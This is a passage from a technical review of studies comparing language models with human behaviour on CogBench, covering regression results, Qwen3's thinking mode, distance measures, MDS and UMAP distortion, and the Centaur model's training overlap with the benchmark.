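$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_j + \beta_1\,\text{size}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{RLHF}_{ij} + \dots + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here y is the metric for model i in family j, u is the offset that the whole family shares, and ε is whatever the features don't explain. The estimate for RLHF can then draw on comparisons within a family, such as LLaMA-2-70 against its chat version. The preprint gives four main results:

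| Feature | Metric | Coefficient, as printed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Average performance | 0.277 ± 0.39 | 14.1 |
| Number of parameters | Model-basedness | 0.481 ± 0.22 | 4.2 |
| RLHF | Meta-cognition | 0.461 ± 0.15 | 5.9 |
| Open source | Risk-taking | −0.612 ± 0.11 | −11.4 |

The first interval, ±0.39, is almost certainly a misprint for ±0.039. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the coefficient, and the standard error is the coefficient divided by the z value. In the first row, the standard error is 0.277 / 14.1 = 0.0196, which gives an interval of ±0.039. The other three rows fit this calculation. An interval of ±0.39 would also include zero, which contradicts the reported p-value of less than 0.001.

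Larger models therefore performed better and were more model-based. But even the corrected interval seems surprisingly narrow, since models in the same family are the same size and the evidence about size comes from differences between only about a dozen base models.

Neither the amount of training data nor finetuning on code had a clear effect on performance or model-basedness. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. The study could easily have missed an effect of finetuning on code, because only three models count as code-trained, all of them versions of CodeLlama.

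Models with RLHF had higher meta-cognition scores. The regression doesn't adjust for accuracy in the restless bandit, so these models may have scored higher because they picked the better machine more often. The effect of RLHF is also harder to separate from that of training on conversations, because all six open RLHF models had been finetuned on conversations, compared with only four of the 23 open models without RLHF. Coda-Forno and colleagues and Binz and colleagues reached opposite results on whether RLHF makes models more human-like overall, and the higher meta-cognition scores don't settle that question.

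Coda-Forno and colleagues expected proprietary models to be more cautious than open ones, because companies often add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, but the proprietary models took more risks. However, there were only six proprietary models. Since most models either never pump or never stop, a single model at the other extreme would change the average of six considerably.

These results are observational, since nobody assigned the features at random. A company that can afford a very large model can usually also afford feedback training and better data. Five of the six proprietary models had learned from human or AI feedback, compared with six of the 29 open ones. A regression can adjust for such differences only with the right information, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the "best available knowledge". They list GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters and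 Claude-2 at 200 billion, although the developers did not publish these sizes. Some entries for open models are doubtful too. Vicuna, for example, is counted as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model with and without RLHF and keep everything else the same.

### Asking for reasoning first

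The effect of a prompt is easier to test, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Coda-Forno and colleagues did this with GPT-4, text-bison, Claude-1, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step, and step-back prompting, which instructs it to identify the general principles first.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in the urn task by an average of 9.0 per cent, and step-back prompting raised it by 3.1 per cent. Step-back prompting, however, raised model-basedness nearly twice as much as chain-of-thought prompting did. The averages give more weight to models with more precise results. Percentages are a poor way to compare changes in a regression coefficient, because an increase of 0.1 counts as 100 per cent if the coefficient starts at 0.1 but 10 per cent if it starts at 1.0.

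Coda-Forno and colleagues treat these changes as improvements, but they don't necessarily make a model more human-like. GPT-4 was already more model-based than people, so becoming even more model-based would make it less like them. Greater accuracy in the urn task can have the same effect, since people depart from Bayes' rule.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Models can now reason at length without a special prompt. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) reran CogBench on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. Qwen3 can answer directly or, in what its developers call thinking mode, write out a long chain of reasoning first. Both modes use the same parameters, so comparing them avoids the differences in size and training that complicate the 2024 study. The comparison shows the effect of thinking before answering, but not the effect of post-training,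 which the model has been through in both modes.

The study mainly tested a prompting method, also called NeuReasoner, as a substitute for thinking mode. At each step, the model chooses two specialised prompts, one inspired by a brain network and one by a theory of reasoning. It answers them separately, then uses both answers to decide what to do next. Each decision takes 11 to 39 model calls. The models' average performance, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is human, was 0.26 with thinking off, 0.92 with thinking on and 1.55 with NeuReasoner. The extra calls alone don't seem to explain the gain. When the 8B model (8 billion parameters) used the same number of calls to take a majority vote or to reconsider its answer, it recovered only part of NeuReasoner's advantage on five of the seven tasks.

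A flaw in these averages is that they include temporal discounting, where a higher score isn't better. Scores on that metric also vary widely, from −4.28 to 3.26, and differ by multiples of about 0.84. Since raw scores are whole numbers from 0 to 19, each step of 0.84 must correspond to one or two raw points, which puts the average person only about 1.2 or 2.4 points from the random agent. Without temporal discounting, the averages are 0.55, 1.00 and 1.41. The 32B model's gain from thinking shrinks from 0.38 to 0.03, because a large drop in the horizon task nearly cancels its improvements in three other tasks.

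The table shows how thinking mode changed each behavioural metric, with the value for thinking off first:

| Behavioural metric (human = 1) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.05 → 1.14 | 0.71 → 1.14 | 0.46 → 1.14 |
| Likelihood weight | 0.11 → 1.10 | 0.40 → 1.10 | 0.48 → 1.10 |
| Directed exploration | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0.12 → 0.67 | −1.13 → 3.18 |
| Random exploration | −0.91 → 7.66 | 3.00 → −0.06 | −1.45 → 1.00 |
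| Meta-cognition | −1.86 → 0.32 | −1.96 → 1.35 | −2.63 → 1.35 |
| Learning rate | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.21 → 1.16 | 0.64 → 1.63 |
| Optimism bias | −0.62 → 1.21 | 0.21 → −1.97 | −0.18 → 0.75 |
| Model-basedness | 0.84 → 5.38 | 2.20 → 6.13 | 3.05 → 6.77 |
| Temporal discounting | −3.44 → 0.75 | 3.26 → 2.42 | −4.28 → −1.76 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 → 0.55 | 0.01 → 0.32 | 0.06 → 0.15 |

Many of these numbers are imprecise. Javadov and colleagues used about 100 trials of the horizon task and 25 of the two-step task, whereas CogBench's default is 100 runs of each. They report an error of ±0.000 for performance on both tasks because they pooled all the trials into a single estimate, which leaves no spread to measure. The 8B model's meta-cognition score with NeuReasoner is 0.11 in one of their tables and −0.24 in another.

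Javadov and colleagues also mark the highest value of each behavioural metric as the best, rather than the one closest to the human average of 1. For the 8B model's likelihood weight, they mark thinking mode's 1.10 as the best, although NeuReasoner's 1.01 is almost exactly human. For random exploration, they mark 7.66, which is farther from the human average than any other number in the table above.

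The urn task shows that a model can come close to people without imitating them. With thinking on, all three sizes have the same two weights, 1.14 and 1.10, and nearly the same performance, as we would expect if they all calculate Bayes' rule correctly and the average person falls slightly short of it. The heavy reliance on the wheel that Coda-Forno and colleagues found in 2024 has disappeared.

Other results from 2024 reappear. With thinking off, the 8B and 14B models both scored about 0 in the balloon task, but the 8B model took more risk than people, while the 14B model took about as much as a random agent. Thinking raised the scores to 0.26 at most. In the two-step task, the 32B model with thinking off was three times as model-based as people but found no more treasure than a random agent, so the link between model-based behaviour and performance did not hold here.

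The most surprising result was on the horizon task, where the 32B model with thinking on explored far more than people and earned less than a random agent. With thinking off, it explored less than people and earned much more, as most models did in 2024. The result comes from a single session, so it may not replicate. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports a more moderate effect. Thinking raised directed exploration to human levels when the machines' payouts stayed the same, but not when they changed over time.

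Thinking mode moved Qwen3 closer to the human score of 1 in 22 of the 30 comparisons in the table. On model-basedness, it moved all three models further from 1, to between 5.38 and 6.77. For the 8B model, seven of the ten metrics moved closer to 1, but the average distance from 1 fell only from 1.42 to 1.34 because model-basedness and random exploration overshot by so much.

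## Reducing a profile to a distance or a map

To decide whether Qwen3-8B's profile as a whole became more human-like with thinking on, we have to combine its ten behavioural metrics into one number. The usual method is to treat a profile as a point in a space with one dimension per metric and measure its distance from the point for the average human. Researchers often also plot the points on a flat map, called a low-dimensional embedding, to show which models lie near the average human.

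### From ten metrics to one distance

On the human-normalised scale, the average human scores 1 on every metric. To get a model's distance from that point, subtract 1 from each of its ten scores, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10} (x_k - 1)^2}$$

This is the Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to ten dimensions. Machine learning papers often call it the L2 distance. A random agent scores 0 on every metric, so its distance from the human is √10, or 3.16.

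Suppose model A is off by 0.5 on all ten metrics, while model B matches people exactly on nine and is off by 1.5 on the tenth:

$$d_A = \sqrt{10 \times 0.5^2} = 1.58 \qquad d_B = \sqrt{1.5^2} = 1.50$$

B counts as slightly closer, although A has no large deviation anywhere. Other ways of combining the deviations give different answers. Adding them up makes B much closer, at 1.5 against 5, while using only each model's worst metric makes A closer, at 0.5 against 1.5. The right method depends on the use. B is a bad model for simulating gamblers, for example, if the metric it gets wrong is risk-taking.

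Whether Qwen3-8B looks more human-like with thinking on depends on the distance measure. In Javadov and colleagues' results, its average deviation fell from 1.42 to 1.34 with thinking on, but its Euclidean distance rose from 6.1 to 8.0. Euclidean distance squares each deviation, which gives large ones extra weight, and two metrics, random exploration and model-basedness, make up 98 per cent of the squared distance with thinking on. In both modes, the model is further from the average human than a random agent is. This is partly because a random agent is always off by exactly 1 on each metric on this scale, while a model can overshoot by any amount.

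A distance also leaves out direction. Two models that score 0.5 and 1.5 on every metric are both 1.58 from the human, but they are 3.16 from each other.

### Scaling and correlated metrics

The choice of scale determines how much each metric counts. Human-normalised scores exaggerate deviations on metrics where the gap between the average human and the random agent is small. Squaring makes this worse, since halving that gap quadruples the metric's contribution to the squared distance. The model that scored 8 for its pumps in the earlier example would add 49, while nine other metrics, each off by 2, would add 36 in total.

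Another option is to divide each metric by its standard deviation among the models. This prevents a metric with a small human–random gap from dominating the distance, but makes the distances depend on which models are in the study. Most CogBench models either never pump the balloon or never stop, so their standard deviation on risk-taking is large. Dividing by it would reduce the metric's weight, even though the models behave very differently from people on it. Adding a few more extreme models would reduce that weight further and change every existing model's distance.

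Correlated metrics can count the same fault twice. A model that misunderstands the urn task, for example, may be wrong on both of the metrics that come from it. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by taking account of how metrics vary together. For two metrics with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, a deviation of 1 on both gives:

$$d^2 = \frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

Uncorrelated metrics give 2, as before. With a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.1, so the two count as little more than one.

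However, ten metrics have 45 pairwise correlations, and 35 models, mostly from one family, are a poor basis for estimating them. Human data would be better if the same people had done all seven tasks, but CogBench takes its tasks from separate studies. A simpler fix is to average the squared deviations within each task first, so that every task has equal weight.

### What the 11.7 per cent means

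Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more human-like by comparing 11 models that had learned from human or AI feedback with 24 that had not. On a two-dimensional map, the RLHF models looked about twice as close to the human. In the original ten dimensions, their average distance from the human was only 11.7 per cent lower than that of the other models. They calculated the ten-dimensional distance because UMAP, the mapping method, is mainly a visualisation tool, so 11.7 per cent is the better estimate of the difference.

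An 11.7 per cent reduction in distance is hard to interpret in terms of behaviour. A random agent could achieve it by moving 11.7 per cent of the way towards people on every metric. It could also achieve a similar reduction, 10.6 per cent, by matching people perfectly on two metrics and staying random on the other eight. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the ten-dimensional profiles only as "normalized", so the scaling is unclear, and a different scaling could give a different percentage.

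The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Coda-Forno and colleagues used regression to adjust for size and model family when testing their other four hypotheses, but here they compared unadjusted averages. The median RLHF model has 70 billion parameters and the median model without RLHF has 13 billion, based on the sizes they list, some of which are guesses. Of the 24 models without RLHF, 18 are LLaMA 2 models or descend from one, so that group's average largely reflects the behaviour of one family. The four pairs of a LLaMA 2 model and its chat version would give a better comparison.

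The result also depends on the choice of tasks. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the Psych-201 study, says that post-training worsened predictions of human behaviour most in language and reasoning tasks. CogBench concentrates on learning and decision-making, so its distance could miss much of that decline.

### Fitting the distances on a plane

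A map of 35 models and the average human has 36 points, with 630 distances between them. A flat map has only 72 coordinates to adjust, so it usually can't show all the distances exactly.

Multidimensional scaling looks for the arrangement that gets them as nearly right as possible. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, gave the method a precise measure of fit, which had been vague in most earlier versions. In the simplest version, a program minimises this sum:

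$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2$$

Here δ is the original distance between points i and j, d is their distance on the map, and w is a weight, usually 1. To make the result independent of the map's size, researchers often report Kruskal's stress-1:

$$\text{stress-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

A value of 0 means that the map reproduces every distance perfectly.

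Some distortion is unavoidable even with four models. Suppose each model matches people on nine of ten metrics and is off by 1 on the other, which is different for each model. Every pair of models is then about 1.41 apart. Three of the models can be placed at the corners of a triangle, but no point on the plane is 1.41 from all three, so the fourth doesn't fit. The best arrangement for all four is a square, with four pairs 1.21 apart and two pairs 1.71 apart. Two pairs now look 41 per cent further apart than the rest, and the choice of those pairs is arbitrary because three different squares fit equally well.

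In this example, adding the fourth model changed the distances between the other three, although their behaviour stayed the same. So a model that appears in different places on two published maps hasn't necessarily changed.

The square's stress is about 0.17. By Kruskal's rule of thumb, a stress of 0.20 is poor, 0.10 is fair and 0.05 is good. In *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022) warn against applying these labels mechanically, partly because stress increases with the number of points. They recommend comparing the stress of the real data with that of shuffled data. Their map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress had a stress of 0.184, close to "poor", but fewer than one in a thousand shuffled datasets fitted as well. Their map of nine measures of managers' performance had a stress of 0.241, and about 29 per cent of shuffled datasets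 fitted as well.

Stress also depends on what the program has to preserve. Metric scaling preserves the sizes of the distances as closely as possible, while nonmetric scaling preserves only their order, as *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) explains. Mair and colleagues mapped the same eight intelligence-test items both ways. The stress was 0.227 when map distances had to be proportional to the originals, but 0.015 when only their order mattered. Even a nonmetric map with very low stress may therefore not support a claim that a model halved its distance from people. In the four-model example, all the distances are tied, so any arrangement would have zero stress in a nonmetric program that can break ties.

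The program improves an arrangement step by step and can get stuck in one that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. Running it from many random starting positions helps. With data on 12 countries, Mair and colleagues tried 100 starts and reduced the stress only from 0.2185 to 0.2178, but they note that solutions with similar stress can differ in how easy they are to interpret.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, the preprint of their 2025 paper, used multidimensional scaling to map Centaur's ten CogBench metrics.

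### How UMAP can exaggerate a gap

UMAP aims mainly to keep near neighbours together, and long distances matter much less. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe two stages. The program first links each point to its k nearest neighbours in the original space and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta - \rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here δ is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1. The program sets σ separately for each point so that the strengths of its links add up to log₂ k.

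Suppose k is 3 and the three models nearest to the average human are at distances of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. Their links have strengths of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The second model is only 10 per cent farther away than the first, but its link is less than half as strong. If the distances were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the strengths would be the same. The human point therefore gets a full-strength link to its nearest model even if every model is very unlike people.

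UMAP then combines the links from both ends, so that a link is strong if it is strong from either side, and arranges the points on the plane. Linked points attract each other and other points repel each other. The program tries to minimise the following sum, in which v is the strength of a link as calculated from the map:

$$\sum \left[ w \log\frac{w}{v} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-v} \right]$$

The left-hand term penalises maps that put neighbours far apart, and the right-hand term penalises maps that put unrelated points close together. But once unrelated points are well separated, their exact distance hardly affects the penalty. With the simple choice v = 1/(1 + d²), moving two unlinked points from 5 to 10 units apart reduces the penalty by only 0.03, while the same move for two fully linked points increases it by 1.36.

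This could explain the RLHF result. If the models nearest to the human mostly had RLHF, UMAP would place the human closer to them and farther from the rest, which could turn a modest difference in ten dimensions into a twofold difference on the map. This is a guess, because Coda-Forno and colleagues don't report which models were nearest.

UMAP maps emphasise fine detail when k is small and show more of the overall arrangement when k is larger. Another setting controls how tightly the points can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. UMAP also samples randomly, so its maps differ from run to run. The axes have no specific meaning, unlike those of principal component analysis, which follow the directions of greatest variation in the data.

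CogBench's dataset is very small for UMAP. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 samples, because the program's approximations can produce poor maps. They also warn that UMAP can show structure where there is only noise. When they ran it on points scattered at random through a cube, low values of k produced patterns that weren't in the data.

Biologists have argued about such maps for years, usually with far more data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, conclude that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data severely, and that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this judgement relied on inadequate measures of map quality. They agree that UMAP doesn't preserve the original distances, but find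 that its maps can still show which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class.

Distances on a map can be misleading even when the dataset is very large. *scBubbletree* includes a UMAP map of 1.3 million mouse brain cells, where pairs of cells that were similarly far apart on the map had widely varying distances in 20 dimensions.

On CogBench's map, then, the clear separation between models with and without RLHF is better evidence than the twofold difference in distance. But the separation also needs checking. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that UMAP can exaggerate differences between clusters. The separation could also come partly from differences between model families.

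### The average person is not a typical person

Even a perfect map would leave out the differences between people if it represented them all by one point. In the two-step task, for example, Binz and colleagues found that some people learn in a purely model-free way, some in a purely model-based way, and others mix the two.

Suppose half of people are purely model-free, with an interaction of 0, and half are purely model-based, with an interaction of 0.80. The average is 0.40. A language model that mixes the strategies equally would get a perfect human-normalised score of 1, although no person in this group behaves that way. A purely model-based language model would score 2 and appear as far from human as a random agent, even though half of the people behave the same way.

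With ten metrics, hardly anyone is close to the average on all of them. If people's scores on each metric are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical distance between a person and the average is √(10 × 0.5²), or 1.58. Model A, which was off by 0.5 on every metric, is the same distance away, so it would be no further from the average than an ordinary person. Only about one person in 6,000 would be within 0.5 of the average. A language model that landed almost exactly on the human point would therefore match the average well but would be very unusual as an individual.

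A more informative measure would be the share of people who are further from the average than the model is. This can be calculated for a single task, but calculating it across all ten metrics would require data from people who had done all seven tasks.

Researchers who want to simulate a population also need to know whether a model can reproduce the differences between people. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* tests this in ten open models. Each model simulated many individuals, who associated words with colours or judged how similar concepts were. The researchers checked whether these individuals differed from one another or all resembled the group average, and found less diversity in models with alignment training such as RLHF. A model could therefore move closer to the average person while becoming worse at representing a population. CogBench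 can't detect this, because it gives each model a single profile.

### What to print beside a map

A map is useful for a first look at many models. It can show that one model is unlike all the others, or that a group of models from different companies behaves similarly. Researchers can then look at the individual metrics to find out why. A model may also appear isolated because of a mistake, such as a script that parsed its answers incorrectly.

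If the only question is which model is closest to the average human, a bar chart of the 35 ten-dimensional distances is enough, and it avoids the distortion of a two-dimensional map. Researchers who do print a map should report these distances beside it, along with the method and settings used to produce it.

They should also report each model's score on all ten metrics, so readers can see whether the model moved closer to people on most metrics or made one large improvement, and whether it falls short of the human score or overshoots it. Where data on individuals exist, a band covering the middle 90 per cent of people would show which deviations are ordinary.

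Each metric also needs an error bar, because noise increases a model's measured distance from the human point on average. A model with exactly human behaviour, measured with a standard error of 0.3 on each of ten metrics, would typically appear about √(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95 away from that point. Two models that behave identically can therefore get different distances if one was run fewer times.

Researchers can check how stable a map is by resampling the data and seeing how far each point moves. When Mair and colleagues tested a map of 16 depression symptoms, leaving out one symptom at a time barely changed it, but resampling the patients' data showed that the position of one symptom, trouble falling asleep, was quite uncertain. The equivalent for CogBench would be to resample each model's runs and to leave out whole families of models, since removing only one of five near-identical LLaMA models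 would change little.

The map also needs a measure of distortion. For multidimensional scaling, this can be the stress and a Shepard diagram, which plots each distance on the map against the original. For UMAP, *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* describes two complementary measures: the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours on the map, and the correlation between original and map distances. With only 36 points, a random map would keep about 29 per cent of those neighbours, so using fewer neighbours, such as three, would make the test more demanding.

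An overall measure of distortion can still hide errors in the distances to the human, which matter most but make up only 35 of the 630. Researchers can report the distortion of those 35 separately. In multidimensional scaling, they can also give these distances a larger weight w, which makes them more accurate but makes the distances between models less accurate.

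## Before and after finetuning on human choices: Centaur

The 35 models that Coda-Forno and colleagues compared differ in size, family and training data, so it is hard to tell why one is closer to people than another. Binz and colleagues instead made Centaur by finetuning a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on records of human choices, and compared it with the original. Since only the finetuning separates the two models, any difference between their results must come from it, apart from measurement noise.

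### The data and the training

The training dataset, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, or about 178 choices per person. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments with public trial-by-trial data that they could put into words without losing much information, and they transcribed each one by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, starting with instructions close to those of the original study and then recording what the person saw, chose and received on every trial. Double angle brackets mark the person's responses.

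The experiments include slot machine games, gambles, memory tests, category learning and planning tasks, but four tasks supply 58 per cent of all choices: picking the odd one out of three objects (24 per cent on its own), pumping up balloons, choosing between described gambles, and choosing between gambles after trying them out. The four-casino task that CogBench also uses supplies 7,392 choices, less than 0.1 per cent.

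Retraining all 70 billion parameters would be expensive, so Binz and colleagues left them fixed and added small trainable pieces called low-rank adapters to the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W. With an adapter, the output becomes:

$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2$$

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α sets how strongly they affect the result. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands them back to full size. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million entries, while the two adapter tables together have about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters add roughly 100 million parameters, an increase of 0.15 per cent.

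The training minimised the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the human responses. The rest of the transcript, such as the instructions and the payouts, served as context but did not count towards the loss, so the model learned to predict what people do in an experiment rather than how experimenters word their instructions. It went through the data once, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. When Binz and colleagues trained it for longer, it overfitted.

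### Predicting new participants

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the other 10 per cent. Centaur's average NLL on the new participants was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. Specialised cognitive models, such as the Rescorla-Wagner model for slot machines, averaged 0.56. A model that gave every actual response a probability of about 64 per cent would have an NLL of 0.44, since e^−0.44 is 0.64. The equivalent probabilities are 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models.

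Finetuning improved the predictions in every experiment, though by very different amounts. When people chose between money now and money later, Llama assigned their choices a typical probability of 48 per cent, worse than a coin flip, and finetuning raised this to 65 per cent. In the four-casino task, finetuning raised the probability only from 58 to 61 per cent.

Binz and colleagues also tested three existing finetuned versions of Llama, one trained for following instructions, one for reasoning and one for a mixture of purposes including role-play. None predicted people's choices better than the original Llama, so Centaur's gain depends on what it was finetuned on.

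The comparison with the specialised models is less clear-cut. Binz and colleagues write that Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment, but the preprint's full results contain two exceptions. One is the horizon task, where the specialised model scored 0.36 and Centaur 0.40 (lower is better). The other is a grammar test, where Centaur lost to a lookup table of how often people gave each answer at each point in the test. The specialised models were also at a disadvantage, because each had to use one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the transcript to adjust its predictions.

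Adjusting to a person's other choices seems to improve Centaur's fit a great deal. For two datasets, one of gambles and one of choices between money now and later, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best fit a model should be able to reach given how much people's choices vary. Centaur exceeded the ceiling in both, which was possible because the estimate treats every choice separately, while Centaur can pick up patterns across a person's choices. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without the others, its fit dropped to about the level of the specialised models, roughly half the ceiling.

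In CogBench, Centaur plays from the first trial itself, so it can't benefit from reading a particular person's earlier choices.

### A new story, a third option and a new subject

Predicting new people in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. The table shows the NLL in three of them, with the equivalent probability in brackets:

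| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Choosing among three apple trees | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The first test changes the cover story of a two-step task. Psych-101 includes two-step tasks about spaceships and aliens, while in this version the participant is a musician who flies on magic carpets to play for genies. The task's structure is the same, and Centaur kept its advantage. The data come from only 24 people, although they made 9,702 choices.

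The second test, Maggie's farm, extends the horizon task from two options to three and replaces points with apple sizes. Psych-101 has no games with exactly three options, but it has some with two and some with four or more, so this is only a small change. The specialised model did badly, scoring close to the 1.10 of random guessing, probably because Binz and colleagues reused parameters fitted to the horizon task, where payouts run up to about 100 points. Those parameters would give an untried option a starting estimate of around 50, which in this task means apples half a metre wide. Llama is therefore the fairer comparison in this test.

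The third test is on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues deliberately kept out of Psych-101 and describe as an entirely new domain. The questions are new, but the rest of the session is familiar because the data come from the same study as the grammar test in Psych-101. In both tests, participants first estimate how many of the 20 questions they will get right, how they will rank against others, and how hard the task is for themselves and for the average person. Each person gave 28 responses, so eight weren't answers to the questions. Centaur had been trained on thousands of people's self-ratings of this kind, and some of its gain may come from these responses. A breakdown by type of response would show whether it does.

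The ratings also raise the average NLL to 1.65, which looks poor beside the 1.61 that random guessing among five answers would give. An open-ended number such as "70 per cent" is much harder to predict than a letter.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur had a lower NLL in all of them, although the difference in a long sequential decision task could have been due to chance. They also trained a smaller model, Minitaur, in the same way from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Minitaur predicted people well in experiments similar to its training data but less reliably in unfamiliar ones, so transfer seems to depend partly on the starting model.

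People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is less predictable, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice also accounted for more of the variation in response times than Llama's did (R² of 0.58 against 0.40). Centaur's internal activations predicted brain activity slightly better than Llama's. For people reading sentences in a scanner, the correlation rose by only 0.007, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

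### When Centaur plays for itself

All the choice predictions above use recorded human sessions. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play three games on its own, adding its choices to the prompt as it went. In the horizon task, it earned about as much as people and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, they compared the spread of behaviour as well as the average. Some of Centaur's simulated sessions were purely model-free, some purely model-based and some a mixture, as with people.

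The third game tested whether Centaur would fail where people fail. In the original study, people predicted other players' choices in economic games. They did well at predicting human players but badly at predicting artificial agents whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64 per cent correct for humans and 35 per cent for the artificial agents.

In the first two games, the simulations show that Centaur keeps the habits it learned from human transcripts even without a human transcript to follow. They don't test transfer, because both games are in Psych-101.

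### Ten metrics, all in the right direction

CogBench applies the same kind of test to seven tasks. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur performed better than Llama on all six performance metrics and was closer to the average human on all ten behavioural metrics, so their two-dimensional map shows a shift towards the human point.

The conclusion that Centaur shifted towards the human profile doesn't depend on the map or on how the metrics are scaled. If a model gets closer to the human value on every metric, each squared difference shrinks, so the total distance falls however much weight each metric gets. The scaling only affects how large the shift looks.

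Binz and colleagues show the metrics as bars in a chart and don't print the values, but in the later journal version they give a z value for each change, which is the change divided by its standard error. A z above 1.64 passes the usual 5 per cent test for a change in the expected direction.

| Task | Performance (z) | Shift towards people in behavioural metrics (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | 6.37 | Prior weight 2.18, likelihood weight 1.13 |
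| Horizon task | 22.18 | Directed exploration 0.53, random exploration 2.01 |
| Restless bandit | 7.32 | Meta-cognition 2.21 |
| Instrumental learning | 0.13 | Learning rate 0.48, optimism bias 0.78 |
| Two-step task | 1.46 | Model-basedness 9.61 |
| Temporal discounting | none | Temporal discounting 2.59 |
| Balloon task | 1.50 | Risk-taking 1.61 |

Five of the ten behavioural shifts pass the test, as do three of the six improvements in performance. The improvement in the four casinos is so small that it may not be an improvement. With ten shifts tested, one might pass by luck, and only model-basedness and temporal discounting meet a threshold strict enough to rule that out.

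Even the weaker results are some evidence of a shift towards human behaviour, because all ten metrics moved in that direction. If each metric were equally likely to move either way, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Metrics from the same task aren't independent, so it is safer to count the seven tasks instead, which gives about one in 128.

A high z means that the change was large compared with the noise, which depends on how many times a model plays. Centaur could therefore have a high z without ending up close to people. The z of 9.61 for model-basedness, for example, could describe a model that started very far from people and ended moderately far from them. Centaur's winnings in the two-step task hardly changed, as we would expect when both strategies earn about the same.

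Directed exploration barely changed, which is surprising because Centaur explored in much the same way as people in simulations of the horizon task. One possible explanation is that CogBench includes too few games to measure this metric precisely.

### How much of CogBench was in the training data

Binz and colleagues report the CogBench result in the part of their paper about generalisation, but Psych-101 overlaps heavily with the benchmark. Comparing the studies behind CogBench's tasks, as Coda-Forno and colleagues list them, with the list of experiments in Psych-101 gives the following:

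| CogBench task | Closest data in Psych-101 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal discounting | 11,937 people answering questions about money now or later | Same study |
| Instrumental learning | 77 people visiting four casinos 24 times each | Same study |
| Horizon task | 439 people in nine experiments | Same study, plus others |
| Two-step task | 687 people in five experiments | Same task, other studies |
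| Balloon task | 1,331 people pumping up balloons | Same task, another study |
| Restless bandit | 30 people choosing between two machines that change suddenly, and 869 choosing among four that drift | Related task |
| Probabilistic reasoning | 128 people estimating the chances of different weather | Loosely related task |

In effect, Centaur trained on five of the seven tasks, which supply seven of the ten behavioural metrics.

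The overlap is closest for temporal discounting, the one task with fixed questions, because Centaur saw how thousands of people answered the same questionnaire. (An example from Psych-101 also suggests that the odd follow-up questions in CogBench's appendix are a mistake. A person who preferred 500 dollars now to 550 in a year was next offered 600 in a year, which is the sensible order.)

The two-step task, which produced by far the largest shift in behaviour, is nearly as close. One of the three Psych-101 studies that use it has the same story as CogBench, including the unreliable spaceships. In the example transcripts from the other two, each ship always reaches the same planet, so those versions are less similar to CogBench's.

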